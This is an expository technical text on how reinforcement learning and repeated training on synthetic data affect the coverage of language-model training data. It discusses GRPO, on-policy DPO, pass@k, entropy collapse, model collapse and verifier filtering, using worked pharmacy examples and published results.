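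A natural way to keep tasks useful is to reward the proposer for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the solver makes eight attempts at a task with a 2% chance of success each time, it fails all eight about 85% of the time, and the task looks impossible. If its chance of success is 98%, it succeeds on all eight equally often, and the task looks trivial. The training data therefore concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty for the current model. These tasks get harder as the model improves, but skills far beyond its current ability rarely enter the data.

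Developers chose what the 400 puzzle environments of Zeng and colleagues cover by writing each generator, and a reviewer can read the list. With *Absolute Zero*, a reviewer can read the task formats and the rules for accepting code, but has to examine the log to learn which tasks the model wrote. The developers could label samples of those tasks and of requests from the intended users by topic and difficulty, then calculate the set difference coverage. If date problems are missing, they can add a few hundred to the stock by hand, much as KataGo's contributors added rings.

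## Which answers a language model samples during reinforcement learning

Adding date problems to the training prompts changes which questions a model practises on, but not how it answers them. Developers usually choose the prompts, so a reviewer can check them before training like any other data set. The responses are harder to check in advance because the current model samples them during training.

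### Balanced prompts, unbalanced responses

Suppose a hospital trains a model to answer pharmacists' questions, using 500 prompts about single drugs and 500 about drug interactions. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a program gives a reward of 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. At the start, half of the answers about single drugs are right, but only one in 1,000 answers about interactions is right.

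Many developers use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others for the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If one response in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong response gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. The same happens if all 16 are right.

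Sixteen attempts at an interaction question have about a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of including a right answer. So about 8 of the 500 interaction prompts affect the model in the first pass, along with practically all the prompts about single drugs. Although the prompts were split evenly, 98% of those that affect the model concern single drugs.

Sampling more responses does not make up for having few prompts. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurately a model can learn to predict rewards from a fixed data set with several scored responses per prompt. When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions, one term in the paper's error bounds shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Therefore, 16,000 responses may be much less useful if they come from 1,000 prompts than if they come from 16,000, and developers should report the number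 of prompts as well as the number of responses.

### Fresh responses or stored ones

Developers could avoid part of the problem by having the initial model write all the responses before training, which would give them a stored data set to inspect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can work this way. It trains a language model on pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labeled, and needs no separate reward model. But in the on-policy version, the current model writes new pairs in every round, and a judge labels them.

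*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the theoretical case for new pairs. It describes each response by a list of numerical features and compares how much those features vary under the target model and under the model that generates the data. If the coverage number C is 400, the target's responses have 400 times the variance of the sampled ones along some combination of features. A high C is bad, as with the concentrability coefficient.

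C depends on how far the sampling model is from the target. In the worst case, it grows like e²ʳ, where r is the distance between their parameters. Each round of training reduces r, so the next round's data has better coverage and reduces r further.

A simplified calculation, without the constants in the proof, shows how quickly this can work. The calculation assumes that the squared distance after a round is C/n, where n is the number of pairs in the round and C is e raised to twice the distance of the model that wrote them. The initial model is at distance 3, so C starts at e⁶, or about 403. With 400 new pairs per round, the distance falls to 1.0, then 0.14, then 0.057, using 1,200 pairs in total. If the initial model had written all 1,200, the distance would be 0.58, and reaching 0.057 would take about 123,000 pairs. The first batch has to be large enough, though, because with only 20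 pairs the formula gives a distance of 4.5, which is worse than the starting point.

Kim and colleagues prove that learning from the initial model's responses alone needs at least on the order of C/ε² pairs to reduce the parameter error to ε. The on-policy method needs on the order of C · ln(1/ε) pairs if C is large enough to dominate. At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C is 10,000 for the first method and about 4.6 for the on-policy method.

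That contrast somewhat overstates the on-policy method's advantage. The method's full requirement is the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits the size of the parameters, so the second term still grows by a factor of 10,000. If C is no bigger than R², on-policy sampling saves little. The comparison also depends on how error is measured. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a fixed data set with suitable coverage can suffice with on the order of 1/ε samples. Their ε is the shortfall in the training objective, which near the optimum grows with the square of the parameter error, so the two results are compatible. If a team accepts a shortfall of 0.01, the matching parameter error is around 0.1, and the factors are about 100 and 2.3.

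The proof also needs several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards.
- The policies are linear softmax policies, which adjust the initial model's probabilities using a weighted sum of fixed features. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a network.
- Some policy of this kind is the target, and the target's responses vary along every feature.
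- The judge applies the true preferences exactly. With a flawed judge, the model converges to the judge's preferences.

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat, with a reward model as the judge. They measured how often an evaluator preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length. The initial model won 31.97% of comparisons. On-policy DPO raised this to 39.83%, 43.16% and 45.44% over three rounds, while the offline version reached 41.26% after three passes over its data. However, the offline model scored higher than the on-policy model on TruthfulQA (57.16 against 55.54) and on a set of science questions (65.61 against 64.51).

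In a second experiment, on summarising posts, the offline model improved for one pass and then stalled or got worse, while the on-policy model improved significantly more over five rounds. However, the offline model reused the first round's pairs for all five passes, so the on-policy model also saw five times as many different pairs. The result supports collecting new data, but it does not show how much of the gain came from a better sampling model and how much from more labels.

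Kim and colleagues also propose a compromise that would suit an assurance case. In each round, half of the data comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features. Developers could generate the fixed half before training, and reviewers could inspect it. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on C. However, this approach requires calculating the fixed distribution for every prompt, using features known in advance, and the paper's main experiments do not test this approach.

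### Answers the initial model almost never writes

On-policy sampling improves coverage only if the first batch contains something to learn from. In the pharmacy example, if the probability of answering a particular interaction question correctly stays at 0.001, a 95% chance of at least one right answer takes about 3,000 attempts, or about 187 passes over the prompt at 16 attempts per pass. Fewer may be enough, because practice on other prompts can raise the probability.

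Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a general version of this limit. Their C is a concentrability coefficient for responses, with the best policy as the target and the initial model as the source of the data. The best policy here maximises reward minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the initial model. When the policy has enough features, a learner must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or sample at least on the order of

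min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

responses.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The learner can keep sampling from the initial model until the response turns up, which takes about C attempts. It can also try changing the model's parameters to make the response more likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a worst case for linear softmax policies. A real network may reach a hard answer through easier ones, as when it learns to look up each drug's effects before comparing them.

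The limit applies to the number of responses the model must write, not the number someone must score. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm samples many prompt-response pairs but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already collected. The number of scores it needs does not grow with C. This could help a hospital where generating answers is easy but a pharmacist has to grade them. In an assurance case, the number of graded responses can therefore be a poor measure of how widely the model searched.

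Searching one step at a time can also help. Suppose a correct answer takes ten steps, and the initial model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete correct answer then appears once in 10 billion attempts. If the training program can return to a partial answer and learn which next steps lead to reward, about 100 attempts could be enough, ten for each step. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind, with token-level coverage in place of C, but they must also assume that a token-by-token model of the same linear form can represent the best policy.

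A penalty for departing from the initial model also limits how probable a response can become. Wu and colleagues show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under such a penalty changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^η, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 5, the factor is 148. A response that starts at 0.1% can rise to about 15%, but one that starts at one in a billion stays below one in 6 million, even if it earns the maximum reward.

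### Does training extend what the base model can do?

Reinforcement learning may add no new abilities if it can only reinforce answers that the initial model already writes. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k resembles Chen and colleagues' coverage profile, but requires only a way to check answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

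Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass@1 is 5.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first probability to 80% and lowers the second to 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 56%. Most users would prefer the trained model, but it has almost stopped producing right answers to the second problem, so further training has little to reinforce there.

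Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
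|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps added 16 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. Over the whole run, the number of test problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, another Qwen model solved 23 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved 19 of those. They conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones.

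Lucky guesses weaken the evidence from mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found it valid for most of them, but on AIME they checked only six or seven problems per model. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program would not pass a full set of tests.

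Even their own data include an exception to the narrowing. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps before falling to 95.4% after 450.

In a post about a newer method, NVIDIA says that its prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) showed that more training steps could expand a model's reasoning boundaries. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run of this type, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Its pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These large gains don't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raises pass@1. Before the run, the NVIDIA model had also learned from solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues agree that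 such solutions extend what a model can do, and they leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning could eventually overtake the base model.

Cai and colleagues tested a combination of the two approaches in June 2026. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and grouped the problems by when the first correct answer appeared. They labeled problems "Frontier" if the model solved them only after attempt 32, and "Beyond" if it never solved them. In each of three rounds, they first trained the model on teacher-written solutions to ten problems from each of these two groups, all close to the limit of what it could solve. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

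Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8. Of 538 cases in which an initial model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the combined method solved 226. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, however, which implies that the combined method failed in 38 cases where the initial model had succeeded. These counts are approximate at best. For one model, the reported percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the paper lists 86.

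These gains do not show that reinforcement learning creates new abilities on its own, because the model also saw up to 60 solutions from a teacher. The main comparison cannot separate the effect of those solutions from that of choosing better problems. However, ordinary reinforcement learning did raise pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% for one model, Qwen3-8B. It also lowered a Llama model's score on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, so the near-zero average includes large changes in both directions.

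Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts a model should get before we say it lacks an ability. A problem has a 50% chance of being solved in 256 attempts if p, the chance of solving it in one attempt, is about 0.27%. If training raises p from one in a million to 30%, the model has gained an ability as measured by pass@256, but already had it as measured by pass@10,000,000. For an argument about whether training data is sufficient, the number of attempts made in training is the more useful cutoff. Developers should also measure pass@k on their own model, because these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and the results varied so much from model to model.

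### Losing variety

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's responses on a few forms even when others are equally good. For example, a model might solve a problem by method A 30% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and fail otherwise. Both methods earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. In the simplest policy-gradient update, each option has a score that determines its probability, and that score changes in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. Both methods become more likely, but A's lead grows because the model samples it more often.

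Developers track how varied a model's sampled answers are by measuring the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is low when the model almost always picks the same token. *Scaling Up RL* describes "entropy collapse", in which entropy drops sharply early in training and the model settles on a narrow set of outputs. This especially hampers GRPO, which learns from differences between responses to the same prompt.

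Repeated rounds can make the concentration worse. Kim and colleagues analyse REBEL, a method that penalises departures from the previous round's model instead of the initial one. Suppose the initial model writes two good answers equally often, and the reward justifies preferring one by 2 to 1. The first round gives those odds, but each later round doubles them, so they reach 32 to 1 after five rounds and 1,024 to 1 after ten. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts the preference the model has already learned, was still improving at 44.07%. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the difference is small, and win rate is only an indirect sign of lost variety.

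Researchers have measured several remedies:

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample more randomly from the trained model | Yue and colleagues | pass@k rises slightly but stays below the base model's |
| Sample more randomly during training | *Scaling Up RL* | Entropy falls later, but still falls |
| Write 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 | Yue and colleagues | pass@128 rises slightly, but the base model still overtakes at large k |
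| Penalise departures from the initial model | Yue and colleagues | Similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 |
| Use a smaller penalty and reset its reference model periodically | *Scaling Up RL* | Steadier entropy and further gains in validation scores |
| Add a few teacher-written solutions | Cai and colleagues | pass@256 rises by 9.8 points on average |

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, which suggests that lost randomness explains only part of the gap.

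The two results on penalties seem to conflict. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this often applies to base models that haven't been fine-tuned, whereas its own model could already reason coherently at the start. Its penalty was also a tenth the size of the one Yue and colleagues tried. By the REBEL arithmetic, though, each reset of the reference model allows further drift, so teams should check the variety of the model's answers after each one.

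The direction of the penalty may also matter. The usual version, reverse KL divergence, averages over the trained model's responses and becomes very large if the model writes something the reference model almost never would. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it mainly penalises the trained model for making those responses much less likely. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that reverse KL keeps a model within what the reference model can already write, and proposes forward KL instead.

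Another remedy is to loosen the limit on each update. GRPO usually caps how much a token's probability can usefully change, for example at 20% in either direction, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one update. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the lower limit at 20% but raises the upper one to 40%, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster. It also skips prompts on which every response is right or every response is wrong. In small tests, such changes improved AIME scores by as much as 5%. Skipping these prompts saves computing power, but it also removes the hardest ones from the data. In the pharmacy example, it would discard nearly all the questions about interactions, although the prompt list would still look balanced.

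### Records for each prompt

To show what a model learned from, a developer must keep records for individual prompts. The most basic record is each prompt's success rate at regular points in training, along with the number of responses and the version of the model that wrote them. The number of responses matters because 16 failures in 16 responses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 17%. With 256 failures in 256 responses, the limit falls to 1.2%. Combining failures from different weeks does not give the same bound for the current model, because its success rate may have changed.

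The second record is the share of prompts with no correct response, broken down by topic. An average over all prompts would hide the problem in the pharmacy example, where about half the prompts have no correct response and nearly all of those concern interactions. Developers should calculate the share on a fixed list that includes prompts the filter skipped, or it will appear to improve whenever they drop a hard prompt. The share of prompts that pass the filter is also useful. According to an automated summary on NVIDIA's page about BroRL, which samples more responses per prompt, this share rose from 41% to 62%.

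Entropy is easy to record, but it isn't enough to measure variety because it can stay high when a model only rewords the same solution. The team can also count the different methods in a sample of correct responses and measure pass@256 on a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps. If pass@1 rises while pass@256 falls, the team can go back to an earlier version of the model or add written solutions before the rarer answers disappear.

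With these records, the hospital could claim, for example, that by the end of training at least 95% of the interaction prompts had a correct response among 64 attempts. A reviewer could check that against the log and see when the correct responses appeared. The timing matters because a model that first answered interaction questions correctly in the last week of training has had little practice at them.

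## Repeated training on synthetic data

The hospital could also save the pharmacy model's answers and train the next version on them. The developers could then inspect the complete data set before training starts, but it would contain few examples of anything the old model rarely produces. As with the bank's loan predictions, each model influences the data that trains its successor, and these gaps can grow over several generations. Researchers call this loss of quality or diversity model collapse.

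### How a rare case disappears

Suppose 1% of pharmacists' questions are about patients on dialysis, and the first model writes questions and answers in the right proportions. In a batch of 100, the chance that none is about dialysis is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on a batch with no dialysis questions and reproduces its proportions exactly, it will never write about dialysis, and neither will any later model in the chain.

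If a batch does include one or two dialysis questions, the category faces a similar risk in the next batch. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two batches and 84% after ten. Occasionally dialysis questions become more common by chance, so their average share over many runs stays at 1%. But the hospital runs the process only once, and in that run the category has probably disappeared.

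The risk that a topic goes missing depends on its expected number of examples. In a batch of 10,000, dialysis is practically certain to appear, but a topic that makes up one in 10,000 examples has the same 37% chance of being absent.

A check on balance can miss this loss of completeness. An analyst who counts the examples of each topic in the latest batch may find the topics evenly represented, because a topic with no examples does not appear in the count. The analyst needs a list of topics drawn up from the operating domain before the first round.

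The spread of continuous data can shrink in a similar way. Suppose a learner calculates the mean and variance of 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve), draws 100 new numbers from a Gaussian with those values, and repeats. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each variance estimate is right on average, but the errors multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With 100 numbers per round, the typical variance halves in about 69 rounds. The mean also drifts, because later rounds don't correct earlier errors.

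Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. Both examples above involve only sampling error. Real models also introduce error because they may be unable to represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, and used the continuations to fine-tune the next model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. They report that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept no real data, although they also give 34 as the average for the first model. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original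 data each time, performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

By the ninth generation, one model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Using beam search to write the continuations probably made the decline worse. Beam search looks for highly probable text instead of sampling at random, so it tends to leave out unusual passages from the first round onward.

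In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The table shows the average loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

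| Model | First model | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, replaced by a growing synthetic set | Fourth, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | not tested | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | not tested | 1.59 |

Keeping the old data also gives later models more data to train on. The growing synthetic set controls for this by matching the total amount, and the loss still rose, so the old data itself made a difference. The second row shows how much damage cautious sampling can do when the old data is gone.

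Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Let E be the error of the first model, trained on real data alone. With equal batches, the error of the n-th model is:

- n · E if each batch replaces the last;
- (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) · E if a synthetic set of growing size replaces the last;
- (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) · E if all the data stays, which never exceeds 1.65E.

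The hundredth model has an error of 100E, 5.2E or 1.63E, depending on how the earlier data is used. The error is 1.63E if all the data is kept, because batch i is then only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds E/i² to the squared error. The error stays bounded even though only 1% of the hundredth model's data is real.

Even when the error is bounded, a model can stop generating some features of the original data. In another experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces. When they kept all the data, the test error rose slowly and the images still varied in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. The models could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph they were given, so they had not lost the ability, but the next batch of training data would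 contain few examples of glasses.

If the original data is kept, every later model can train on any dialysis questions in it. But if the first 100 questions included none, adding synthetic batches will not supply them.

### What counts as collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some define it as a rise in average error, which can mean any rise, a sharp rise or growth without limit. Others define it as a loss of diversity, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of things that never occur in real data. One concerns how much a model improves with additional data.

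Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required the error to keep growing, cited the result as evidence that keeping old data prevents collapse.

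When a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its squared distance from the original, averaged over many runs, grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this growth, not the vanishing tails. In any single run, however, the mean eventually settles, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The growth in the average therefore comes from a few extreme runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what is likely to happen in a single run, since developers cannot afford to train a large model many times. *Context Collapse* (2026) likewise prefers results that hold with probability 1 to results about averages. An assurance case is about one particular model, so it needs claims that apply to a single run.

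Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error will not grow catastrophically in large models, because developers keep real data and improve its quality. They also expect models to lose some rare data, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly. Experiments with accumulated data support the forecast about average error, though two of the four researchers also worked on those experiments, so the forecast is not an outside judgement. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and data sets could amplify collapse.

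Their argument about timescales is only partly reassuring, because rare items can disappear long before total collapse. In a simple resampling model, they calculate that total collapse, when only one kind of item remains, would take trillions of generations with the amount of text now available. But with 100 equally common topics and batches of 100, about 37 topics are missing from the first batch, even though total collapse takes hundreds of generations. A developer should therefore claim something specific, such as that the model still answers dialysis questions correctly, and not just that it has avoided collapse.

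### Checking data before training on it

Developers usually have a model generate answers, then retrain it only on those that pass a verifier's check. The verifier might be a person, a program that runs code or a stronger model. It can add information that the model lacks, so repeated training may improve the model rather than merely preserve it.

Suppose a drug's half-life is 10 hours, and the model's answers scatter around 9. The checker uses a reference book that wrongly gives 10.5, and rejects answers too far from that figure. The accepted answers average more than 9, so retraining on them raises the model's average. If each round halves the distance to 10.5, the average rises from 9 to 9.75, then 10.125, then 10.31. The error falls from 1 hour to 0.25 and then 0.125. The hospital would do best to stop after these two rounds, because the error rises to 0.31 in the third and then approaches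 0.5.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a general version of this for linear regression. If θₖ is the model after k rounds and θ_c is the centre of what the verifier believes, then

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling error,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges to the verifier's beliefs, right or wrong. A stricter verifier of this kind changes how quickly the model gets there, but not where it ends up.

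Their experiments also show early gains that level off. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier scored highest. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000, so the generator indirectly drew on far more real data than its original 500 images. With weaker verifiers, improvement stopped early or quality declined.

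In a second experiment, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds. The verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then stabilised, while a model retrained without the filter stayed near its starting score.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyze the case where the checker has access to the true answers. They start with a linear model with d coefficients, trained on n real examples. Its typical prediction error is e = √(d/n). The model answers m new questions with random noise of size σ added, and the checker accepts every answer within δ of the true value. Retraining leaves two kinds of squared error, one inherited from the old model and one from random noise in the accepted answers. The table gives their rates, without constants, for retraining all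 the coefficients.

| Condition | Inherited error | New sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | e² | dσ²/m |
| Loose check (δ above e) | e² · min(1, (δ/σ)⁴) | dσ · min(δ, σ)/m |
| Tight check, ample noise (δ below e, e below σ) | e² · (δ/σ)⁴ | dδσ/m |
| Tight check, less noise (δ below σ, σ below e) | e² · (δ/σ)⁴ | dδe · (1 + 1/(nσ²))/m |
| Tight check, very little noise (σ below δ, δ below e) | e² | dσ²e · (1 + 1/(nδ²))/(mδ) |

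The rates hold only when n is at least a constant multiple of d and there are enough accepted answers to estimate every coefficient. The rates in the last two rows require more accepted answers than the others.

With 20 coefficients and 2,000 real examples, e is 0.1. If σ is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the inherited error falls by a factor of about 256, before constants, because this much noise scatters the answers to each question on both sides of the truth, and the narrow window accepts them almost evenly. If σ is only 0.01, the same check barely reduces the error. With so little noise, the model gives nearly the same wrong answer to a question every time, so the checker mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already answers well.

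Sheen and Zhou also follow the process over many rounds. If the check is tight enough relative to the noise, there are enough samples, and the initial error is no larger than the noise, each round multiplies the contribution of the initial squared error by at most 2(δ/σ)⁴/9. The theorem doesn't specify how tight the check must be, but if δ/σ = 1/2 is tight enough, the factor is at most 1/72. Sampling error of order dδσ/m remains however many rounds follow. When the check is loose, reducing the initial error by a fixed proportion takes at least a constant multiple of (δ/σ)² rounds, so progress can be very slow.

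A stricter check is not always better, even with a perfect checker, because it leaves fewer examples. If developers retrain only some coefficients, errors in the frozen ones also affect which examples pass. Sheen and Zhou tested the approach on real sentence pairs, checking the model's similarity scores against human scores. Error was lowest at intermediate strictness, whether they retrained all the coefficients or half of them. The human scores were noisy, which may also have made the strictest checks less useful.

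### How a filter removes hard cases

Suppose a batch contains 900 ordinary pharmacy questions and 100 about dialysis. The model gets 90% of the ordinary questions right but only 20% of the dialysis questions. A perfect checker keeps the 810 correct ordinary answers and the 20 correct dialysis answers. The batch's accuracy rises from 83% to 100%, while the share of dialysis questions falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the next model writes its own questions in the new proportions and has the same success rates, the dialysis share falls to about 0.5% after the second check.

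An imperfect checker can add to the problem by rejecting correct answers that look unusual. It may also accept wrong answers, or answers that carry hidden traits of the model that wrote them, but these are problems of accuracy more than completeness.

Yi and colleagues kept the digits balanced by choosing the best 10% of images separately for each digit, since otherwise the easiest digits would have dominated. Their verifier still rejected more of the images that were hard to generate, so unusual ways of writing a digit could disappear even though every digit kept its quota. This problem doesn't arise in their theory, which keeps the same number of examples for every direction in the data. Sheen and Zhou instead draw questions at random, so the filter distorts the mix in their results.

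The hospital could make up for the lower acceptance rate by generating 4.5 times as many answers per dialysis question, but the accepted answers would still come mainly from the easier questions. For a question the model never answers correctly, someone has to write the answer or get it from another source.

### Choosing new questions near the limit of a model's ability

A checker determines which answers are acceptable, but developers also have to decide which questions to add. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that synthetic data could make a model better at what it already did well and worse at what it did poorly. After training on accumulated synthetic data, a Llama model improved at arithmetic problems about money and data but got worse at those involving algebra and scheduling.

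The KITE method first looks for the learner's weak skills. A language model tags each training problem with the skills it requires, and a statistical model from educational testing estimates which skills the learner has mastered. The learner then writes 2,000 new questions aimed at the weak ones. To make the questions more varied, the sampling program raises the probability of lower-ranked tokens.

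KITE next has the learner answer each question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving less weight to improbable answers. Close agreement suggests that the question is too easy or that the learner is confidently wrong, while wide disagreement suggests that the question is too hard. KITE therefore selects 500 questions whose disagreement scores fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles, and GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, checks and standardises the answers. KITE then adds these examples to all the earlier data and trains a new copy of the original model.

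The table compares KITE with Self-Instruct and with training on human data alone, by average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds. In Self-Instruct, a model writes new tasks from a few examples without targeting its weaknesses.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data and Self-Instruct | Human data and KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.45% | 72.86% |
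| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 60.04% | 61.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.70% | 48.44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.90% | 45.23% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.56% | 59.19% |

KITE gained between 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points over human data alone. Adding Self-Instruct's data gave worse results than adding none for all five models, even though the same verifier had checked its answers. This is good evidence that correct answers alone do not make synthetic data sufficient. When Luo and colleagues removed the search for weak skills from KITE, the Llama-3-8B average fell to 43.2%, slightly below the model's starting average.

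The gains are small, and on the hardest science benchmark they are within the variation between runs. In a longer test, a Llama model kept improving for nine rounds, but by less each time. GPT-5-mini supplied information from outside the loop, so this was not pure self-improvement. More importantly for completeness, Luo and colleagues did not remeasure the individual skills after using KITE, so the higher averages do not show whether algebra and scheduling recovered.

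### Records for synthetic data

A developer should record the share of real data in each generation, both overall and by category. The overall share can fall far without harm, as the regression results show, but a single category may depend on very few real examples. If the hospital has 20 real dialysis questions and trains each new model on a random tenth of its collection, each model has a 12% chance of getting none of them. The team should therefore set a minimum number of real examples for each rare category.

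Each synthetic item also needs a record of the model that wrote it and of the data that model had learned from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In such networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes only from stable sources, but unstable sources can cause collapse in the models that learn from them. The label "synthetic" alone does not distinguish these cases. The label "real" can also be misleading, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their original data.

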